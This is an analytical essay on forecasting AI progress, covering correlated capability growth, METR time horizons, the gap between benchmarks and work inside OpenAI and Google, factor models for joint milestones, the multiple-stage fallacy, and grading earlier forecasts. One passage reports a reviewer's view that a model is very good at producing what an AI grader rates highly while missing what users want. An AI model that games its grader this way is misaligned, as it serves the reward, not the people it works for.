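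A shared cause of progress affects the correlation between capabilities' growth rates only when its own growth rate changes. If training compute grew by exactly the same factor every year, it could cause most of the progress in every capability and contribute nothing to this correlation, so growth rates would look nearly independent in past data. If compute later stopped growing, all the capabilities could slow at once, and a forecaster who had relied on the past correlation would be surprised by how many forecasts failed together.

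Some evidence suggests that growth rates have changed together. Growth in the ECI and METR's time horizons seems to have sped up in 2024, and growth in Krakauer's general factor also picked up around the middle of that year, when developers began to release reasoning models. But these measures overlap in what they test, and all three accelerations reflect the same event. One shared acceleration can't show how often capabilities speed up or slow down separately.

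Yearly data since 2019 give only about seven growth rates for each capability. A correlation of 0.5 from seven independent observations has a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.91. Measuring growth every month would add little information, because major advances are few and each affects many months.

### Correlated forecast errors

Forecast errors for two capabilities can be correlated even if the capabilities grow at different rates. Suppose one capability usually doubles every four months and another every year. If training compute grows more than expected, both may improve faster than forecast.

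If errors in the forecasts of A and B have a roughly normal distribution, the expected surprise in B after a surprise in A is:

surprise in B = ρ × (spread of B's errors / spread of A's errors) × surprise in A

Here ρ is the correlation between the forecast errors for A and B, and spread means standard deviation. If both spreads are 1.5 doublings and ρ is 0.3, a forecaster who sees A beat its forecast by one doubling should expect B to beat its forecast by 0.3 doublings. Mistakenly using the correlation of about 0.88 in Krakauer's raw scores would raise the forecast for B by nearly three times as much.

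The size of the revision also depends on how uncertain each forecast was. If B is twice as unpredictable as A, the same surprise and correlation raise the forecast for B by 0.6 doublings. A small correlation can therefore justify a large revision if the forecast for B was very uncertain.

Measurement can create correlated errors that have nothing to do with capability. If two benchmarks share questions that leaked into a model's training data, both scores will be too high. Running both tests with the same software can have a similar effect. A forecaster who sees two unexpectedly high scores may raise forecasts for a third capability, even though the model has improved at neither of the first two.

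None of the six studies of AI benchmarks measures ρ, the correlation of forecast errors. The closest evidence is the correlation that remains after removing the trend, but this is a poor substitute because it includes differences between strong and weak models released at about the same time. The patent studies are closer to a forecaster's problem because they measure growth over time and test predictions on later data. They found that linked fields help predict a field's growth, but that most fields also have a good deal of growth that their neighbours don't predict.

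## How far progress on tests carries over to other work

Working out how fast each capability is growing takes measurements over time in several fields, not just a comparison of models' scores on different tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons on nine benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths contests, science questions, self-driving and operating a computer. The doubling times range from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about four months.

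Over three years, a horizon that doubles every four months becomes 512 times as long. One that doubles every 2.5 months becomes more than 20,000 times as long, and one that doubles every 17 months becomes only about four times as long. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a field could start by assuming a doubling time of four months, but should allow for a much slower pace.

AI has also progressed further in some fields than in others. METR expects time horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Operating a computer has lagged well behind programming. *Where's my ten minute AGI* cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks on which people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task. The best AI systems of the time scored a little over 40%, although they could do software tasks that took people about an hour.

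A gap between two time horizons can be converted into a delay by counting doublings. The horizon for software is 40 to 100 times as long as the one for visual computer use, a difference of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, computer use stays about two years behind.

### Why gains might spread, and why they might not

Better algorithms and more pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text) improve many capabilities at once. If most progress comes from such shared inputs, fields that lag should follow the software trend, staying roughly the same distance behind.

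Reinforcement learning may spread its benefits less evenly, because it needs a reward for each attempt. A computer can check a maths answer or run a program's tests in seconds, but finding out whether a research direction was good may take months. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described striking gains during 2025 in fields with easily checked answers. The best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark. Most of these gains came without larger training runs.

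If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks drives most progress, performance on other tasks should improve more slowly, widening the gap. But a lagging field could catch up quickly once developers find a good way to score its tasks. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes a model that fits this account. He says it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, though he reports that most other feedback was also negative.

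The two accounts can both be partly right. A model might learn to notice its mistakes while training on maths and then do the same when it writes a report, so reinforcement learning could help with tasks that nobody can score automatically.

METR's nine benchmarks can't show which of the two accounts is right. The accounts make different predictions about work without clear right answers, but most of the benchmarks consist of tasks that have clear right answers.

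### Tasks that need judgement

Kinniment and colleagues gave models some tasks of this kind for their November 2026 update. One task was to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

These results are compatible if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. A forecaster who counted useful designs would then see no progress, because the count is still zero, even though the ratings have clearly improved. But the ratings don't show how fast models are improving, because nobody knows how large the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is, or whether the next step will be the same size. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult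 to establish.

In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments for one of the five tasks in its tests of Opus 5.5. Once people have rated a set of arguments, developers can test some kinds of judgement automatically by comparing a model's ratings with the human ones.

Other work is easy to score but slow to improve. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed.

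METR let six models attempt the speedrun, with up to $10,000 for each run. It then estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and the AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more than the person with a smaller budget and less with a larger one. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, which is enough for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

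The models had trouble finding good ideas, as Greenblatt's agents did. Poor feedback doesn't explain why they contributed so little, because a computer can time a training run exactly. The project's maintainer thought he could use about 70% of their ideas in principle, but many weren't very original. The test dates from July, and The Decoder notes that results could differ with the newest models.

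Newer models seem to help people with research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the study compared two models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It was also a pilot that covered only one task, with a result that a computer could measure.

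### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also measure how often agents succeed at the work their own staff give them. OpenAI published estimates of this success rate for 2026, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Length of task | Success rate in March | Success rate in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

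The pattern only partly fits the idea that AI is best at checkable work. Agents succeeded 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, although a computer can test much of that code. They did far better at communication, which is much harder to score automatically. The comparison may be unfair, since the communication tasks could be shorter.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates a 16-minute horizon for OpenAI and puts the horizon inside Google at about nine minutes at 80% success. The horizons estimated from ECI scores are about 8.8 hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as his figure, and about 6.2 hours for Google, 41 times as long.

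The ECI-based estimates are inferred by assuming that the rule of five ECI points per doubling still holds for the newest models. But the rule would have to be very wrong to explain the whole gap, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points.

### What the gap measures

An hour of work means different things in the two datasets. METR's times are for people new to a project, and Naam says that, by some estimates, an expert in the field is up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would take, a 16-minute task there could take a newcomer up to 160 minutes. The gap could then shrink from 33 times to as little as 3.3 times, which is less than two doublings. Naam acknowledges the difference but stresses that the gap is larger than tenfold.

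The correction matters when comparing AI's ability on the two sets of tasks. But a company that wants to know how much of its researchers' work it can hand over to AI should use the researchers' own times, which give the shorter horizon.

Real tasks are also messier than test tasks. Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, far above the average of 3.2 for METR's tasks. METR adds that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a computer scores it. This part of the gap does reflect a weakness of AI, or at least of the tests.

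Naam raised OpenAI's figure, which makes AI look better, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. He says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

The size of such an adjustment can matter a lot at 80% success. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, it would have to succeed at all the others, however short the tasks were.

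### A constant gap or a slower trend

If horizons at work are always 33 times shorter than on tests but grow at the same rate, they reach any given length five doublings later. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's November update, the delay is 18 months. Naam accepts that exponential growth would make up for even a 100-fold gap in about seven doublings. He makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, citing as evidence that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict.

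Four months is a short time to test this. At METR's pace the horizon would have only slightly more than doubled, so a modest error in either month's estimate could hide most of the growth. Google's data cover a single period and can't show a trend.

OpenAI's figures for March and October cover a longer period. In October, agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, while in March they succeeded at 23% of tasks half as long. At success rates in this range, the horizon therefore more than doubled in seven months.

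We can roughly estimate the growth at 50% and 80% success by fitting METR's success curve to the two rates in each month, treating the tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In the last row of the table, we assume for illustration that 15% of tasks were impossible in both months and measure success on the rest.

| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
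| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% success, leaving out impossible tasks | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes happens to match Naam's, though his includes adjustments that this calculation leaves out.

The 50% horizon grew at close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Between March and October, agents improved more in log-odds on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve and put the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. This could mean that agents are becoming capable of harder work faster than they are becoming reliable, which would support Naam's view.

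Impossible tasks could also explain it, because they limit how much success on short tasks can rise and so hold back the 80% horizon. In the example, leaving them out doubles the October horizon and cuts the doubling time from 19 months to seven. Adjusting for impossible tasks can therefore change the trend as well as the level.

None of these doubling times is precise. Each month's curve is based on only two success rates, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. If we assume instead that the curve was equally steep in both months, the horizon doubles about every three and a half months at every success rate, which is almost exactly METR's pace. So we can't tell from OpenAI's figures whether the gap is constant or widening.

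Forecasts depend heavily on which it is. The next table starts in October 2026 and shows when the 80% horizon would reach a 40-hour working week.

| 80% horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours, estimated from ECI scores | 3.6 months | June 2027 |
| 16 minutes, inside OpenAI | 3.6 months | December 2028 |
| 16 minutes, inside OpenAI | 7 months | End of 2030 |
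| 16 minutes, inside OpenAI | 19 months | Early 2038 |

The first two rows are 18 months apart, which is the delay caused by a constant gap. A doubling time of seven months adds another two years, and a doubling time of 19 months adds more than nine years.

Some evidence suggests that the gap between performance on tests and on other work stays constant. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. However, METR's tasks are all fairly tidy, so this may not hold for the messiest work. ErnestScribbler's checks changed time horizons much more than doubling times, which suggests that errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans would also mostly change the horizons by a constant factor.

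METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic is weak evidence about whether the trend is slower in other work. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the estimate applies to tasks that are easy to measure, and Naam's argument is about tasks that are harder to measure. Naam also complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

Changes in how people use AI complicate comparisons over time. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents harder tasks in October than in March because the agents had improved, success rates would understate the progress. If the researchers had instead learned which tasks agents do well and did the rest themselves, success rates would overstate it. Giving each new model the same set of past tasks would avoid both problems, as long as the answers hadn't leaked into its training data.

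## Combining forecasts of several capabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of reaching a milestone in programming by the end of 2028, and the same chance of reaching milestones in mathematics and biology. To forecast the chance that AI reaches all three by then, the forecaster also needs to estimate how correlated the milestones are. The chance is 12.5% if they are independent and 50% if they can only arrive together.

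### The one-factor model

The simplest way to add a correlation is to split progress into a shared part and a specific part, as in the earlier model of growth rates:

progress = √ρ × F + √(1 − ρ) × E

F is the part of progress that all the capabilities share, and each capability also has its own E. F and the Es are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots keep the variance of progress at 1 and make the correlation between any two capabilities equal to ρ. Progress is measured relative to the forecast, so AI reaches a milestone that was forecast to have a 50% chance if progress is above zero.

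Lenders use the same model for loans that might default together in a recession. *Estimating Default Probability and Correlation using Stan* (2024) traces the model to Vasicek's 1987 work.

Once F is fixed, the milestones are independent, which makes the model easy to work with. The table uses a ρ of 0.7.

| Shared part F | Chance of each milestone | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 94% | 82% |
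| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| −1 | 6% | 0.03% |

Averaging over all the values F might take gives a 31% chance of all three.

For milestones with even odds, there are exact formulas, which Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, credit to Sheppard and David. With arcsin in radians and the same ρ for every pair, they are:

P(both of two) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π

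P(all of three) = 1/8 + 3 × arcsin(ρ)/4π

If ρ is 0.7, arcsin(ρ) is 0.775, so P(both) is 0.25 + 0.123, or 37.3%. Dividing by the 50% chance of A gives P(B | A) = 75%.

| ρ | Both of two | P(B given A) | All of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 75% | 31% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 86% | 39% | 61% |

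The model is symmetrical, so the chance that AI reaches none of the three milestones equals the chance that it reaches all of them. Both rise from 12.5% to 31% as ρ goes from 0 to 0.7, while the chance of a mixed result falls from 75% to 38%. The expected number of milestones stays at 1.5 throughout. The correlation therefore doesn't matter to someone who cares only about that average, but it matters a great deal to a government that could cope with one or two of these milestones but not with three.

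A ρ of 0.7 is close to the correlation in Krakauer's detrended benchmark scores, though the correlation between forecast errors may well be lower.

### More milestones and unequal odds

When ρ is 0.5, the chance of reaching all of n milestones is 1/(n + 1). F and E then have equal weight, so AI reaches a milestone when F is greater than −E. F and the n values of −E are independent draws from the same distribution, and AI reaches every milestone only if F is the largest of them. For ten milestones the chance is 9%, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. Pinasco and colleagues show that for large n the chance falls roughly in proportion to n^(1 − 1/ρ), apart from logarithmic factors. At a ρ of 0.7, doubling a long list of milestones cuts the chance of reaching them all by only about a quarter. If the milestones were independent, doubling the list would square the chance.

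Most real forecasts aren't at 50%, so the forecaster moves the threshold to match the probability. A milestone with an 80% chance needs progress above −0.84, and one with a 30% chance needs progress above 0.52. A spreadsheet can draw F and the Es many thousands of times and count how often both capabilities pass their thresholds. At a ρ of 0.7, this happens in 29.5% of draws, compared with 24% for independent milestones. If AI reaches the less likely milestone, the probability of the other rises from 80% to 98%. If it reaches the more likely one, the probability of the other rises only from 30% to 37%, because reaching an easy milestone is weak evidence of unusually fast progress.

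Capabilities can also depend on the shared part to different degrees. *Copula-Based Factor Model for Credit Risk Analysis* (2020) gives each item its own weight on F, and the correlation between two items is the product of their weights. Ten capabilities then need ten weights instead of 45 correlations. Suppose programming and mathematics each have a weight of 0.9, robotics has a weight of 0.4, and each of the three has a 50% chance of success. Success in programming then raises the chance of success in mathematics to 80%, but in robotics only to 62%.

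### Multiplying the probabilities of many steps

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of at most 1.6%. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Under Silver's estimates, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*.

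The one-factor model shows what may have gone wrong. Suppose each stage has a 50% chance of being passed when considered alone, and ρ is 0.5. The chance of passing all six is then 1/7, or 14%. The chance of passing the last two after passing the first four is 1/7 divided by 1/5, or 71%. The correlation is a convenient guess, so the closeness to 75% is partly luck. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than people thought, and so more likely to pass the next two.

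Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his list of what goes wrong:

- People multiply the probability of each stage considered alone, when they should use its probability given that all the earlier stages have happened.
- They ignore other routes to the outcome, so some of the stages on the list aren't necessary.
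- They avoid probabilities near 100%, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, because P(A and B and C) always equals P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). But Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rule don't adjust the later probabilities enough, because imagining that four unlikely things have happened changes their minds less than seeing them happen would. He thinks the whole method is bound to fail.

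jefftk, whose own estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had held up as a bad example, accepts that the adjustment is hard. He replies that he did use conditional probabilities, and that businesses get fairly good results when they estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step. That is a fair defence for sales, where a business can measure each step on thousands of customers. Forecasts of advanced AI have no such data.

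### A forecast with ten steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
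| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| Caution or trouble caused by AI doesn't | 90% |
| War doesn't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
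| All ten | 0.4% |

The product is very sensitive to errors that all go in the same direction. If every step were half as likely to fail, so that 60% became 80% and 16% became 58%, the product would be 30 times as high, at 12%.

In a comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an Effective Altruism Forum user objected that cheap AI and mass production of chips are strongly correlated, which makes their joint probability higher than the product of their individual probabilities. But the paper's probabilities are already conditional, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who wrote it, say they would have given some of the steps far lower probabilities without assuming success at the earlier ones.

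A longer critique in the same discussion objects that AGI might not need all ten steps. Conditional probabilities don't remove this objection, because they only give the right chance that all ten happen. The critic compares the forecast to giving the sum of five normal variables a 1/32 chance of being above its average, on the grounds that each variable has to be above its own. The true chance is one half, because a high value of one variable can make up for a low value of another. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, and a war might only slow AI down.

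The reply was that the paper counts only wars and other shocks severe enough to delay AGI beyond 2043, and that probabilities ranging from 16% to 95% are hardly overconfident. The two sides agreed that much of their dispute was about how quickly AI would speed up its own development. If AI does this quickly, one early success makes most of the later steps much more likely.

The critic's objection seems right for the steps about algorithms, running costs and chips, which trade off against each other. A forecaster could instead estimate the total cost of doing the work and ask whether it falls far enough. The objection is weaker for the step about robots, since the paper's definition of AGI covers nearly all valuable work, including physical work.

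Joseph Carlsmith raises similar worries about his own estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which also multiplies conditional probabilities for a series of premises. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the final estimate. He also treats the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true.

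Arguments that *at least one* of several things will happen can make that outcome seem too likely, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 65%. If all ten depend on the same condition, the chance could be as low as 10%.

### Scenarios whose parts fit together

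Forecasters can also overestimate the chance of a joint event. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and the geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and their geometric mean was 0.47%.

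The combined event can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman call the error of judging it more likely the conjunction fallacy. They suggest that people more naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. An invasion would be a good reason to suspend relations, so the story seems plausible even though the invasion is improbable.

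Forecasters can make the same error with correlated capabilities. Suppose success in programming is 50% likely. At a ρ of 0.7, that success would make success in mathematics 75% likely, and success in both would make success in biology 83% likely. The chance of success in all three is 50% × 75% × 83%, or 31%, which is less than the chance of success in any one of them, even though each success seems to follow naturally from the last.

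Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Scenarios bias estimates towards outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. For example, a detailed story about AI transforming science will be more vivid than a list of 20 small reasons why it might not.

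### When the correlation is uncertain

A forecaster who isn't sure of ρ should calculate the joint probability for each plausible value and average the results, rather than averaging the values of ρ first. With three milestones, the two methods usually give similar answers. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the chance of reaching all three is 32%, against 31% for a ρ of 0.7. With many milestones, the answers can differ a lot. In an extreme case, where ten milestones are equally likely to be independent or perfectly correlated, the chance of reaching all ten is about 25%, while using the average ρ of 0.5 gives 9%.

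Uncertainty about the general pace of AI also creates correlation by itself. Suppose the forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be in a fast period, when each milestone has an 80% chance, or a slow one, when each has a 20% chance. Within either period the milestones are independent. Each milestone has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of reaching two given milestones is (64% + 4%)/2, or 34%, as if ρ were about 0.54. So even if progress in mathematics doesn't cause progress in biology, the two forecasts are correlated if the same mistake about the pace would make both wrong.

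One round of results isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) shows that a shared factor and a suitably varying default probability predict exactly the same distribution for the number of loans that default in a single period.

### When extreme outcomes are more correlated

In the one-factor model, the link between two milestones weakens as they become less likely. The table keeps ρ at 0.7.

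| Chance of each milestone | Chance of both | P(B given A) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 75% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 47% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 27% |

This may be wrong for AI, because some causes of extreme progress would affect nearly every capability. Suppose milestones A and B each have a 1% chance, and half of that 1% comes from the possibility that AI automates AI research and quickly reaches both. Then P(both) is at least 0.5%, and P(B | A) is at least 50% instead of 27%. This would not show up in past data, because a scenario with a 0.5% chance has almost no effect on the correlation in ordinary years.

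A similar problem arises in lending, where investors can buy slices of a pool of loans, and some slices lose money only if a large share of the loans default. *Credit models and the crisis* (2009) reports that analysts often use the same ρ for every pair of borrowers, but that for some slices no single value reproduces the market price, and for others more than one does. *Copula-Based Factor Model for Credit Risk Analysis* represents bad markets by giving the shared factor a lower average and a wider spread.

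Someone forecasting AI can do much the same by giving F a separate distribution, with a higher average, for a world in which AI has automated research. The joint forecast is the average of the forecasts for the two worlds, weighted by each world's probability. Most of the chance of reaching several extreme milestones together will usually come from the automated world, so the probability assigned to that world matters more than the exact value of ρ.

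## Checking forecasts for consistency and against outcomes

A forecaster can test a forecast before its date arrives by working out the pace of progress it implies, and afterward by comparing it with what happened. Time horizons suit both tests because the gap between any two can be measured in doublings.

### The pace a date implies

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel conducted from 20 April to 11 May. In one question, panelists forecast when an AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's benchmark. The longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an AI reaching eight hours by 2030.

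Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes log₂(8/1.5), or 2.4 doublings. They would take about ten months at four months per doubling, or 17 months at seven. If we read the experts' answer as the middle of 2030, it implies 21 months per doubling, three times the doubling time in METR's original trend.

The panel also forecast what the longest 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026, so we can compare the pace each group expected before and after that date.

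| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Date for eight hours | Doubling time until end of 2026 | Doubling time after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

The experts' medians imply one doubling at about METR's long-run pace, then a doubling time of nearly three years. Such an abrupt slowdown needs an explanation even if METR's trend is wrong. But perhaps no single expert expected it, because the median answers to two questions can come from different people. The superforecasters were closer to the trend than the experts, although they had been the more sceptical group in METR's pilot survey on AI research, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025).

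One possible reason is a high chance of a long stall. Suppose a forecaster thinks the trend will either stall for decades or reach eight hours in about 17 months, give or take a factor of two (one standard deviation). Their median date for reaching eight hours would be mid-2030 only if they put the chance of a stall at 47%. Under Lindy's law, a seven-year-old trend has a 17% chance of ending within 17 months. With a 17% chance of a stall, the median date would be around the end of 2027.

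The 80% horizon was about 42 minutes in late 2025, already above the easy range that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, and it more than doubled in the next five months. That range could otherwise be another reason the earlier pace is misleading.

A third reason is that a panellist could reasonably have expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours long before METR was able to confirm it. An 80% horizon of that length usually goes with a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours, and METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR also does not test some models.

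METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, somewhat below the four hours Naam gives. This model alone accounted for about 90% of the growth, measured in doublings, that the experts expected by the end of the year. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings, or between five and ten months at the two paces.

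AI may have reached the experts' 2030 milestone in September 2026. If the working week that Faisal reports for Astra is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the usual gap between 50% and 80% horizons implies an 80% horizon of 6.7 to 10 hours. This estimate is for tasks like METR's, and Naam's figure for work inside OpenAI is still 16 minutes.

### Scoring forecasts of the time horizon

A forecast's error in doublings is log₂(outcome/forecast), where both values must refer to the same set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, to about 3.6 hours, so comparing a forecast on the old scale with an outcome on the new one could add 0.6 doublings to the apparent progress.

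Ryan Greenblatt wrote Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* in August 2025. At the start of that year, he had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August. After seeing GPT-5, he expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended METR's trend and predicted that models would manage eight-hour tasks by the middle of 2026.

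The table also includes the central trajectory from the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) says this trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The other rows use 50% horizons unless marked.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted horizon | Outcome | Miss in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast case | Early 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 1.2 too high |
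| *AI 2027*, central trajectory (80%) | April 2025 | 120 hours by end of 2026 | About 8 hours in September | Heading for about 3 too high |
| Greenblatt, 170 days per doubling | August 2025 | 18 hours by September 2026 | About 40 hours | 1.2 too low |
| Schrittwieser | September 2025 | 8 hours by mid-2026 | About 16 hours | 1 too low |
| Cotra's median | January 2026 | 24 hours by end of 2026 | About 40 hours in September | At least 0.7 too low |
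| Ge and colleagues' sigmoid | February 2026 | Never much above 5 hours | About 40 hours | 3 too low |
| Panel's median expert (80%) | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | About 8 hours in September | About 1.2 too low |

Most of these misses are small. METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a doubling or more in each direction, and five of the seven rows depend on Astra's reported horizon. If that figure is double the true value, Greenblatt's second forecast was nearly right, but the sigmoid would still be two doublings too low, and *AI 2027*'s trajectory would be even further above the data.

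Schrittwieser's forecast of an eight-hour time horizon required a doubling about every six months from GPT-5's original 2 hours 17 minutes. If METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 is right, models passed eight hours in February 2026, about five months early. Extending the trend was the right method, but he assumed too slow a pace.

The forecasts that were too high date from early 2025, and the later ones were all too low. Greenblatt made both mistakes. In August 2025 he thought that o3 might have caused a one-time jump and that progress since then was closer to the historical average. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. A few months later he raised it to just under 30%.

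A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* asks how much forecasts should change as new data arrive. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, the squared changes from the first forecast p through the final outcome should add up to p × (1 − p) on average. For a first forecast of 25%, that is 0.19. The squares of Greenblatt's two changes add up to about 0.03, so they aren't a sign of overreaction.

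### *AI 2027* as graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by pace. If progress predicted to take 10 months actually takes 20, the pace is 50%. Averaged by category, quantitative progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

At that rate, events the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after 49 months, in May 2029. But the average depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the median pace of the individual predictions was 84%. At 84%, the same events would happen in mid-2028.

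The individual results varied widely:

- *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The best score was 74.5%, up from 72%, so models made about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, while the scenario had leading companies there in June.
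- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the central trajectory, but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph the authors originally published, which contained an error.

The central trajectory's good grade was weak evidence for its shape because the trajectory grows faster than exponentially, so most of the growth was still to come. It required the horizon to double more than seven times in 2026, and by September the horizon had doubled about three and a half times.

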